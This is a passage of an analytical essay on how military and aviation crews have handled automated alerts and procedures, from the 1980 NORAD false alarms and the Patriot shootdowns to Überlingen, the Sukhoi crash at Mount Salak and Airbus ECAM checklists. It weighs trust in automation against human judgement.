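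The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, a step meant for a possible attack, when everyone already believed that the data were false. He wanted to end the incident and make sure that all the command posts knew there was no attack. The conference triggered its usual precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The duty officer's purpose was sensible, but other people followed their own procedures in response to the conference, and those procedures did not take account of why he had called it.

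After June 1980 the military turned some of what the officers had done into rules. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and added a display showing what it was sending out. The command centres also kept special voice circuits open so that staff could identify false displays quickly, according to a 1980 memo from the National Security Archive.

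People who studied the alarms disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, gave Carter a similar assurance about "human safeguards". GAO thought that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the outcome depended partly on circumstances. Officers might have launched the bombers or done something more drastic if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been worse. The June alarm was fairly easy to judge because the sensors had detected no missiles and the numbers made no sense.

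Hart and Goldwater noticed some confusion at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong, and they asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of a false alarm. They thought checklists would be essential under that pressure, but doubted that anyone could write one for every scenario. Under the new comparison rule, a controller who checks the sensors before alerting the bombers is less likely to be misled by a faulty chip, but the check uses up some of the few minutes the crews would have to escape missiles from a submarine near the coast.

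## Air defence crews that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

NORAD's officers had minutes to question an alert, and at first bomber crews only started their engines, which they could switch off again. An air defence crew may have less than a minute, and its prescribed response may be to fire a missile. Crews have made fatal mistakes both by following procedure and by breaking it. In 2003 American crews shot down two friendly jets while acting as they had been trained to. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down an airliner and, by Iran's account, fired without the approval its rules required.

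### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot units had no general duty to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down an RAF Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by how they flew, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to fit such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The UK Ministry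 of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, found that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence.

Several things might have exposed the mistake, including the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal with a coded reply.

| What might have exposed the mistake | Why it did not |
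|---|---|
| An encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about |
| An unencrypted IFF reply | The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes |
| A wider picture of the air traffic | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| A change in the Tornado's flight path | The crew fired before it happened |
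| Practice at recognising false alarms | Training had concentrated on generic threats |

The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply added little evidence, although it looked like corroboration. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that IFF's encrypted mode had performed very poorly during the war, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy if friendly aircraft often fail to reply.

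The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of an Army general. The two figures may measure different things, such as the whole encounter and the final decision. The RAF inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure of about a minute is probably more reliable. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

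The Board thought that Patriot's operating protocol suited a different war. It was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, which the Board rounds to 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. By Hawley's count, American units made 11 engagements, two of them against friendly jets. Those two mistakes were a tiny fraction of the 41,000 flights but 18% of the engagements, because real targets were so rare. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because all nine real targets were ballistic missiles and the only "anti-radiation missile" that an American crew engaged was the Tornado.

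Trust in the computer also had benefits. The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage.

#### The second look that failed

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before the system fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but told units to put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch.

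Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to be prepared and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk on 2 April and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

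Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible precaution meant to protect a human decision, but the order that ended the standby also removed that decision. The precaution thus became a failed adaptation of the kind Dekker describes.

In 2007 Hawley wrote that the computer had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. By 2017 he was describing a false track that matched no real object, and he doubted that the launch crew had ever known for certain that they had engaged the jet. If the later account is right, White might have been saved if the crew had known what interference looks like on the screen, or what the launchers would do when they came off standby. Better training in telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved him.

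An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight.

### Why drills produced trust

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers the mode reasonable there, since Safeguard's operators would have been fighting the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace. The Army introduced it in 1984 with guidance that units should not use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army became very confident in it. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

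The Army board that investigated the shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Hawley builds his argument on this criticism. A drill teaches a crew to get from a symbol on the screen to the correct action quickly and without mistakes. But the symbol is the computer's interpretation, and if it is always correct in training, the crew never practises questioning it. Instructors then judge readiness by performance in the same drills, so nobody discovers that the skill is missing. Hawley calls such crews brittle, a word engineers use for software that copes only with the situations its designers foresaw. These crews are least able to help when the software fails in a situation its designers did not foresee.

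Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information never reached crew training or written procedures. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. Unit culture instead emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Hawley describes the result as automation bias, but he mostly blames the people who had made design and training decisions years earlier.

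In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about automatic mode, and one of the board's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But this is his own account of his forecast, and two shootdowns cannot show that better-trained crews would have held fire. The RAF's inquiry partly supports him. It called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained but noted that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It listed firing doctrine and training as only one of eight contributory factors. A more sceptical crew would still have had no identifying signal from the aircraft, an incomplete picture of the sky and little time to decide.

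### The training Hawley recommends

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that crews should still practise normal operations until they are thoroughly competent, and then train for situations in which the routine fails.

For that second stage they take up the Defense Science Board's call for confusing scenarios that contain "unbriefed surprises". They warn that after a group has used a scenario about three times, its members recognise it and start playing to win the exercise. Instructors therefore have to present each fault as one example of a larger class, and trainees have to be free to make mistakes. Afterwards the instructor should explain why each decision was right or wrong.

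Crews should also learn how reliable the computer is, and when and why it fails, so that they know when to trust it and when to check it. Developers would have to test the system until it failed and then be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not manage to adjust their trust in this way.

The paper cites about 5,000 hours of deliberate practice, or two years of full-time work, as the minimum for an entry-level expert. It also compares how long different organisations took to qualify people for similar jobs.

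| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot control assistant (enlisted) | About 9 months, including maintenance training |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28–40 months |

Trainees in the two longer programmes spend much of their training working in the unit or control centre before they take full responsibility. Hawley and colleagues think trainees pick up tacit knowledge during this work, but do not report whether Israeli crews make fewer mistakes. The comparison therefore shows only that the US Army was unusually quick to declare people ready.

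The Army adopted parts of this advice. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new feature, Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement and replaced the improvised use of standby. The laboratory and the Air Defense School also demonstrated the new style of training with a serving Patriot unit, with positive results. Units could then obtain the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which Hawley thought mattered more. The Army also kept moving people to other posts before they had become experts.

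By 2017 trainees were practising on incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the computer's classifications, but their courses were not much longer. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) described a training tool for the decision to fire. The same kinds of incident still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

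Hawley had become more pessimistic by then, and wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then stepping in at the right moment. This weakens his earlier case for training. If even experts do the job poorly, a feature such as Weapon Safe, which makes the system wait for a person, may prevent more mistakes than another year of instruction.

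### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences prepared for American retaliation. A few hours later, flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv. A mobile air defence unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators said the crew had not correctly reset the system's north after the unit changed position. The error rotated the directions on the operator's display by a little over 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away to the north-west seemed to be flying in from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules required the centre's approval before firing, but the operator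 fired without it.

Like the fault in the Soviet satellite system, the alignment error made a working sensor give a false picture. However, the rotation would not have changed the target's measured height, speed or steady climb, which were all consistent with an airliner. Other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning, and an operator who compared their known routes with the display might have discovered the error before flight 752 appeared.

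Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, published its forensic team's findings in June 2021. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it rejected Iran's report as an explanation. Iran had described a misaligned launcher, a failed message and an unauthorised launch, but gave little evidence for them and did not explain why they had happened or why nobody had caught them. The team placed responsibility on more senior officials, who had expected an American attack and still left the airspace open to airliners.

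The claim that the operator broke the rules comes from Iran, which was investigating its own armed forces and had an interest in blaming a junior soldier. Canada's team had no access to the operator or to Iranian military records, so it could criticise Iran's account but not replace it with one of its own.

Both crews were poorly connected to their headquarters. American rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence in that situation. By Iran's account, its rule required an operator who received no answer from headquarters to hold fire. If so, the Iranian rule was better, and the passengers would have lived had the operator obeyed it.

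### What the captain of the Sides knew

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. As it came closer, some crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain fired two missiles at it, killing 290 people. Navy investigators later found from the ship's recordings that the airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian IFF code.

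David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides about 18 miles away, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. According to the Navy's inquiry and an article he wrote the following year, he too thought of it as an F-14, but he did not think it was behaving like an attacker. It was climbing, and his crew detected no radar signals from it. He also knew that the F-14 was mainly a weapon against other aircraft and had little known ability to attack ships.

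Almost all of this information was also available to the Vincennes, which had the altitude on its own displays and could listen for radar signals. The two ships differed in how they used the label "F-14". Carlson kept comparing the aircraft's behaviour with what an attacking F-14 would do. On the Vincennes, the label and the expectation of an attack seem to have shaped how the crew read the altitude, so that they took evidence against a threat as evidence for one.

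Carlson was also in an easier position. His ship was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it. If he was wrong, the Vincennes would probably be hit, not his own ship, so his calm does not prove that he would have judged better as captain of the Vincennes.

Hawley found no mention of the Vincennes shootdown in 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot, although the incident was well known in his field and the ship's Aegis system had much in common with Patriot.

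### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, more than 36 years after the Vincennes, the Navy repeated some of these mistakes. The cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea during an attack by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. It shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18s, though nobody died, and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the jet, which was serving as a tanker, as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's crew assumed that the interceptor was chasing a drone or a cruise missile until they saw it turn towards them.

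The Houthis had fired cruise missiles at the ships that day, so the crew had good reason to expect another. Knowledge of the wider situation had helped Petrov doubt his alarm, but it made a false identification more believable to this crew.

The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that a target may be friendly. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that by the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to use it. The investigation described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the rest of the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board, in which a sailor who thinks a colleague is making a mistake speaks up and keeps insisting. This lack of challenge between colleagues differs from the main worry of Patriot's critics, which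 was that operators could not question a computer.

### Holding fire and opening it

Petrov's call in 1983 and the Iranian launch in 2020 may both have departed from procedure, but Petrov's call made the use of a weapon less likely, while the Iranian operator fired one. Wrongly holding fire harms the crew and the people it is protecting, whereas wrongly opening fire harms people in an aircraft who had no part in the decision and usually do not know it is being made.

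A crew also has longer to reverse a decision to hold fire than a decision to launch. A crew that holds fire can still shoot ten seconds later if the target is not yet too close. Once it has launched, it has very little time to correct a mistake. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, but only if they recognise the error before the interceptor reaches the aircraft.

The cost rule for acting on an alert can take account of this. P is again the chance that the alert is true, and C_F and C_M are the costs of wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire. Let *q* be the chance that a friendly aircraft will reveal itself if the crew waits, and *r* the chance that a real missile will get through because of the delay. Waiting, and then firing if nothing has changed, does less harm on average than firing at once when

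(1 − P) × *q* × C_F > P × *r* × C_M

Suppose that 80% of alerts are true, that waiting would expose 60% of the mistakes (*q*) and that the two kinds of error do equal harm. Waiting is then better as long as it lets through fewer than 15% of real missiles (*r*). These numbers are illustrative, but *q* was probably high for the crew that shot down the Tornado, given the inquiry's finding about the flight path. When a ballistic missile is seconds from impact, *r* may be close to 100%, and waiting will usually do more harm than good.

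A rule that always favours holding fire can also get people killed when the threat is real. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific approval before firing, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask for approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction caused no deaths.

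## Collision and terrain warnings that pilots are told to obey

Regulators want pilots to obey cockpit warnings of another aircraft or high ground immediately, without first checking whether they are true. This is partly because a pilot who responds to a false warning usually has only to climb or descend for half a minute, whereas a missile crew that responds to one may kill people. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Germany because one crew obeyed its collision warning and the other disobeyed its own by flying the opposite way. In 2012 a captain switched off a terrain warning shortly before he flew into a mountain.

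### How the collision warning works

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. It calculates each aircraft's range from the time the reply takes, reads its altitude from a code in the reply, and finds its direction with a special antenna (Harman, 1989, *TCAS*).

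Every second, the TCAS computer recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic", when 48 seconds remain. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. If the aircraft are still on course to pass too close when 35 seconds remain, the computer issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb". The pilot should respond within five seconds and reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. A later advisory, "increase climb", raises the rate to 2,500. TCAS never advises a turn.

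If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. Suppose the two aircraft are at the same height and each crew takes five seconds to react, leaving 30 seconds to manoeuvre. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 750 feet in that time (ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate).

| First crew | Second crew | Vertical gap when they pass |
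|---|---|---|
| Descends as advised | Climbs as advised | 1,500 feet |
| Descends as advised | Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends as advised | Descends against its advisory | None |

A crew that ignores its advisory loses half of the separation that the two aircraft's advisories are meant to create, and a crew that manoeuvres in the opposite direction loses all of it, however well the other crew flies. To depart from an advisory safely, a pilot would therefore have to know what the other pilot is about to do as well as whether the alert is true.

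### The Überlingen collision

The danger was already apparent in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flights and told the crew of a Japan Airlines jumbo jet to descend. TCAS advised a climb, but the captain descended towards another Japan Airlines jet, whose crew was obeying a TCAS advisory to descend. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, and a violent evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

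On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a controller working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. The visual alert that should have warned him of the conflict was out of service, and he was busy with a delayed flight and a faulty telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to telephone him, but could not get through.

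The controller needed to order the Tupolev's crew to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft properly separated, but he gave the order a minute too late.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | Crew begins to descend as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew begins one |
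| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the two instructions. A copilot who had no official duties on that flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller interrupted the discussion with a second order, which, in the BFU's view, confirmed the pilots' decision. He also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

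The crew had some reason to trust the controller. He had a radar picture of the whole area, and he told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, so descending seemed to take them away from it. They could also see the Boeing's lights. But nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's height at night from its lights, and the controller's radar picture was up to 12 seconds old and did not yet show that the Boeing was descending. The system for sending TCAS advisories to controllers was not in use, so he could not see that the crews had been advised to do the reverse of what he wanted.

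The controller's late order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had ignored TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The TCAS advisories would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

#### What the crew's manuals required

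The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent, so whether the crew departed from procedure depends on which passage is applied. The manual prohibited manoeuvres in the direction opposite to a TCAS advisory, and the descent clearly broke this rule. But it also listed the response to an advisory as a recommendation, and described controllers' instructions and keeping watch as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional aid. The crew could have found support for the descent in these passages.

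The international rules were also unclear. In a volume of technical specifications, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) told pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, but its operating procedures left them free to use their "best judgement". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the rules differently.

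The two crews had also trained differently. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, and the captain had done so again the week before. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course and practised in a parked aircraft, but their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights. That year the commander had made 12 flights abroad with it and the instructor four, and the airline said neither had experienced a TCAS incident. Both had thousands of hours' experience of following controllers' instructions.

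In 2003 ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) describes the same duty. Engineers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse an advisory during an encounter, but only if the aircraft would pass further apart that way and were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes a new version that revises the reversal logic and addresses pilots' wrong-way responses to the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust". Europe now requires this version.

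### How often pilots comply

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for passenger and cargo jets at about one per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate around 1970. Controllers resolve most conflicts before TCAS issues an advisory, so the low rate does not show that pilots obey it.

Radar provides a more direct measure, because aircraft now transmit their advisories to the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined 12 months of flights over western and central Europe. It checked whether aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after each of 1,176 advisories. *What's Going On Up There?*, a summary of the work by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that pilots followed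 only 38% of advisories. In 58%, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly.

The first figure makes pilots look worse than they are. The standard test checks the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds. TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration, so a pilot who responded exactly as the designers assumed would narrowly fail. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and also checked at 12 and 16 seconds. They found that pilots often failed to correctly follow advisories to climb or descend, however long the advisory lasted.

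*TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The pilots reported that they had not followed 15% of advisories and had responded in the opposite direction to 6%. The survey figure is lower than the radar figure, probably in part because a pilot who responds slowly or too gently would still report having complied. The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The radar study did not examine reasons, so it cannot separate these decisions from slow or clumsy flying. It found that aircraft passed further apart vertically when pilots followed the advisory correctly and closer together when they did not. If some pilots had good reasons for departing from advisories, their successes were not enough to change the overall result.

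Pilots have few chances to get better at responding to advisories. The study recorded 1,256 initial advisories in just over nine million flight hours, about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every ten years. That is far too little practice to develop the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein think deserves trust, so pilots have to learn the response in a simulator. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that about 5% of pilots who had been involved in an event where a crew did not follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

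Some newer airliners, including the Airbus A380, can fly the advisory on autopilot. 50SkyShades reports that a manufacturer introduced the technology partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The autopilot should remove most of the delays and wrong-way responses in the radar data. It will also respond to a false advisory, although the pilot can still disconnect it.

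### False advisories near Washington

On 1 March 2025, several airliners and Coast Guard aircraft near Reagan National Airport received collision warnings when there was no conflicting traffic. One crew, alerted at about 1,200 feet, told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*. Another reported two traffic advisories. Some pilots took evasive action. They had good reason to take the warnings seriously, because a month earlier a collision near the same airport had killed 67 people.

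Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy and the Secret Service had been testing equipment against drones. The Navy was apparently using the same radio band as TCAS, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had warned both against it. The FAA's acting head confirmed this account when Cruz asked him, FlightGlobal reports. But the Secret Service denied having tested anything that day, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. House Transportation Committee Democrats later wrote that the FAA had found that the Secret Service operated its counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. The denial and the finding could both be true if the Secret Service was using the equipment rather than testing it.

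The pilots who took evasive action were right to do so, even though no other aircraft was there. They had no quick way to tell whether a warning came from interference or a real aircraft, and abandoning an approach takes only extra fuel and time. The nearby collision had also raised their estimate of the danger, much as the Houthi attacks did for the Gettysburg's crew, but the pilots' mistaken response harmed nobody.

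Repeated false advisories could still make pilots less likely to obey real ones, though a study of American air traffic controllers found little sign of this "cry-wolf" effect. The best protection is to stop the interference. An airline could not sensibly ask its pilots to judge which advisories near Washington were real, because real aircraft could still come close while the equipment was causing false advisories.

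### The terrain warning at Mount Salak

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares an aircraft's position, height and path with a stored map of the ground. Unlike TCAS, it does not depend on another aircraft's equipment or another crew's response. A pilot who knows that its warnings depend on the map can easily attribute an unexpected one to a map error.

On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet took off from Jakarta to show the new airliner to potential buyers. The crew asked to descend to 6,000 feet and fly a circle to the right, and the controller approved. The captain, who was flying, was distracted by a long conversation unrelated to the flight. He stopped turning, left the circle without noticing and headed towards Mount Salak, a volcano about 2,200 metres (7,200 feet) high.

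Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its findings on the crash in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012). The first warning came 38 seconds before impact, according to FlightGlobal's summary. *SU95, manoeuvring near Jakarta Indonesia, 2012* describes a "terrain ahead, pull up" warning followed by six "avoid terrain" alerts, all within 18 seconds. The captain then switched the system off because he assumed that the database was wrong. All 45 people on board died. The investigators' simulation indicated that the crew could still have avoided the mountain up to 24 seconds after the first warning. If so, they still had about six seconds after the last alert in which a climb could have saved them.

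The captain's explanation was possible, since terrain databases can contain errors and this was a new aircraft far from home. But a real mountain would have produced the same series of warnings, so he needed evidence from outside the database.

The quickest check was to compare the aircraft's altitude with the highest ground on a terrain chart. Mount Salak's summit was about 1,200 feet above the aircraft, so the chart would have shown that the warning could be true. The compass would have shown that the aircraft was no longer turning, and therefore that it was not where the captain thought. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, would also have helped, though perhaps too late. It typically gives no reading above about 2,500 feet, so at an altitude of 6,000 feet it would have shown nothing until the ground below had risen to about 3,500 feet.

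The controller's approval was weak evidence that 6,000 feet was safe. Lacagnina (2013), in *Circle of Confusion*, reports that the investigators criticised the lack of minimum altitudes for controllers to use when directing aircraft in that area, and the lack of a system to warn controllers about aircraft that were too low. The controller was poorly placed to correct the captain's mistake.

Petrov also suspected that a new system had made an error, but he looked for other evidence, whereas the captain stopped looking once he found a fault that could explain the warning. The captain could have climbed first and checked the database afterwards.

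### When obedience is the better rule

The main reason to obey a terrain warning is that an unnecessary climb does far less harm than a crash. If it does one ten-thousandth as much harm, a pilot should climb whenever the chance that the warning is true is above about one in 10,000. Even a captain who is 99% sure that the terrain database is wrong should therefore climb. The exception is when the pilot can clearly see that there is no high ground ahead, which is difficult at night or in cloud.

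The consequences of a wrong decision also favour obeying TCAS, but the pilots' limited information matters more than it does with terrain. The BFU concluded that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This was certainly true at Überlingen. In daylight a pilot may see the other aircraft well enough to judge that it will pass safely, and the FAA guidance that the BFU quotes allowed pilots not to follow an advisory if they were certain of this. But pilots' and controllers' associations warn, FlightGlobal reports, that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the display.

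Coordination is the other main argument for strict obedience, but it did not apply directly to most encounters in the radar study. Only one aircraft received an advisory in 912 of the 1,084 encounters (84%), so a pilot who departed from it was not going against advice coordinated with another crew. But pilots cannot tell from the cockpit which kind of encounter they are in. Under German guidance at the time of Überlingen, they could therefore decline to manoeuvre if they had identified the other aircraft and saw no need to move, but they should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. This distinction is sensible because a crew that stays level still benefits from the other crew's manoeuvre.

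Strict obedience works only if pilots know which instruction comes first. The Tupolev's manual gave terrain warnings priority over TCAS, which makes sense because a pilot should not descend into a hill to avoid an aircraft. It did not make clear whether TCAS or a controller took priority. An advisory leaves no time to work out priorities, unlike a long checklist, whose steps crews have sometimes reordered when time was short.

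TCAS also cannot warn pilots of every danger. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and if another aircraft reports the wrong altitude, the advisory may be wrong too. On the Tupolev's version, resolution advisories stopped below 900 feet during a descent, because manoeuvring near the ground is dangerous. The collision near Washington in January 2025 happened at about 300 feet, too low for a resolution advisory. Pilots in these situations still have to look out of the window and listen to controllers.

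The Boeing's pilots at Überlingen are the hardest case for the rule. When they obeyed the TCAS advisory to descend faster, they closed the small vertical gap that had opened between them and the Tupolev. They could have survived by climbing or levelling off, but they had no reliable way to know that the other crew was descending too. If pilots could reverse an advisory whenever they suspected this, both crews might do so at once and still collide. The TCAS computers can exchange messages before they reverse an advisory, so it was safer to improve the reversal logic than to give pilots more discretion.

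## Flight crews that skipped or reordered checklist steps

Pilots have almost no time to question a collision advisory, but when their aircraft is damaged they may have an hour, and they can check other instruments or look out of a window to see whether a checklist step makes sense. The crews of Qantas flight 32 in 2010 and US Airways flight 1549 in 2009 each departed from a checklist, and everyone on board survived. Swissair flight 111, which crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, is the usual example of a crew that followed procedure for too long. All three cases are more complicated in the investigators' reports. The Qantas crew followed most of their checklists, and the Swissair crew probably could not have saved the aircraft by abandoning theirs.

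### How an Airbus ranks its faults

Airbus calls its fault-message system ECAM, for electronic centralised aircraft monitoring. When a measurement leaves its normal range, ECAM shows a message, the checklist for that fault and often a diagram of the affected system. It sorts faults into three levels.

| Level | Meaning | Signal | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The fault affects the safety of the aircraft | Red, with a sound | Respond immediately |
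| 2 | Something is abnormal | Amber, with a different sound | Take note, then act |
| 1 | A system has degraded | Amber, no sound | Take note |

If several faults occur together, ECAM shows them in an order its programmers fixed in advance, with the most important first. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For some switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one before it is used. Airbus expects the crew to finish each checklist before starting the next, although a more serious fault can interrupt it. If a message disappears, the crew can stop working on that fault. Once the list is clear, ECAM displays a status page listing the systems that no longer work and the limits that now apply to the flight.

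### The engine burst on Qantas flight 32

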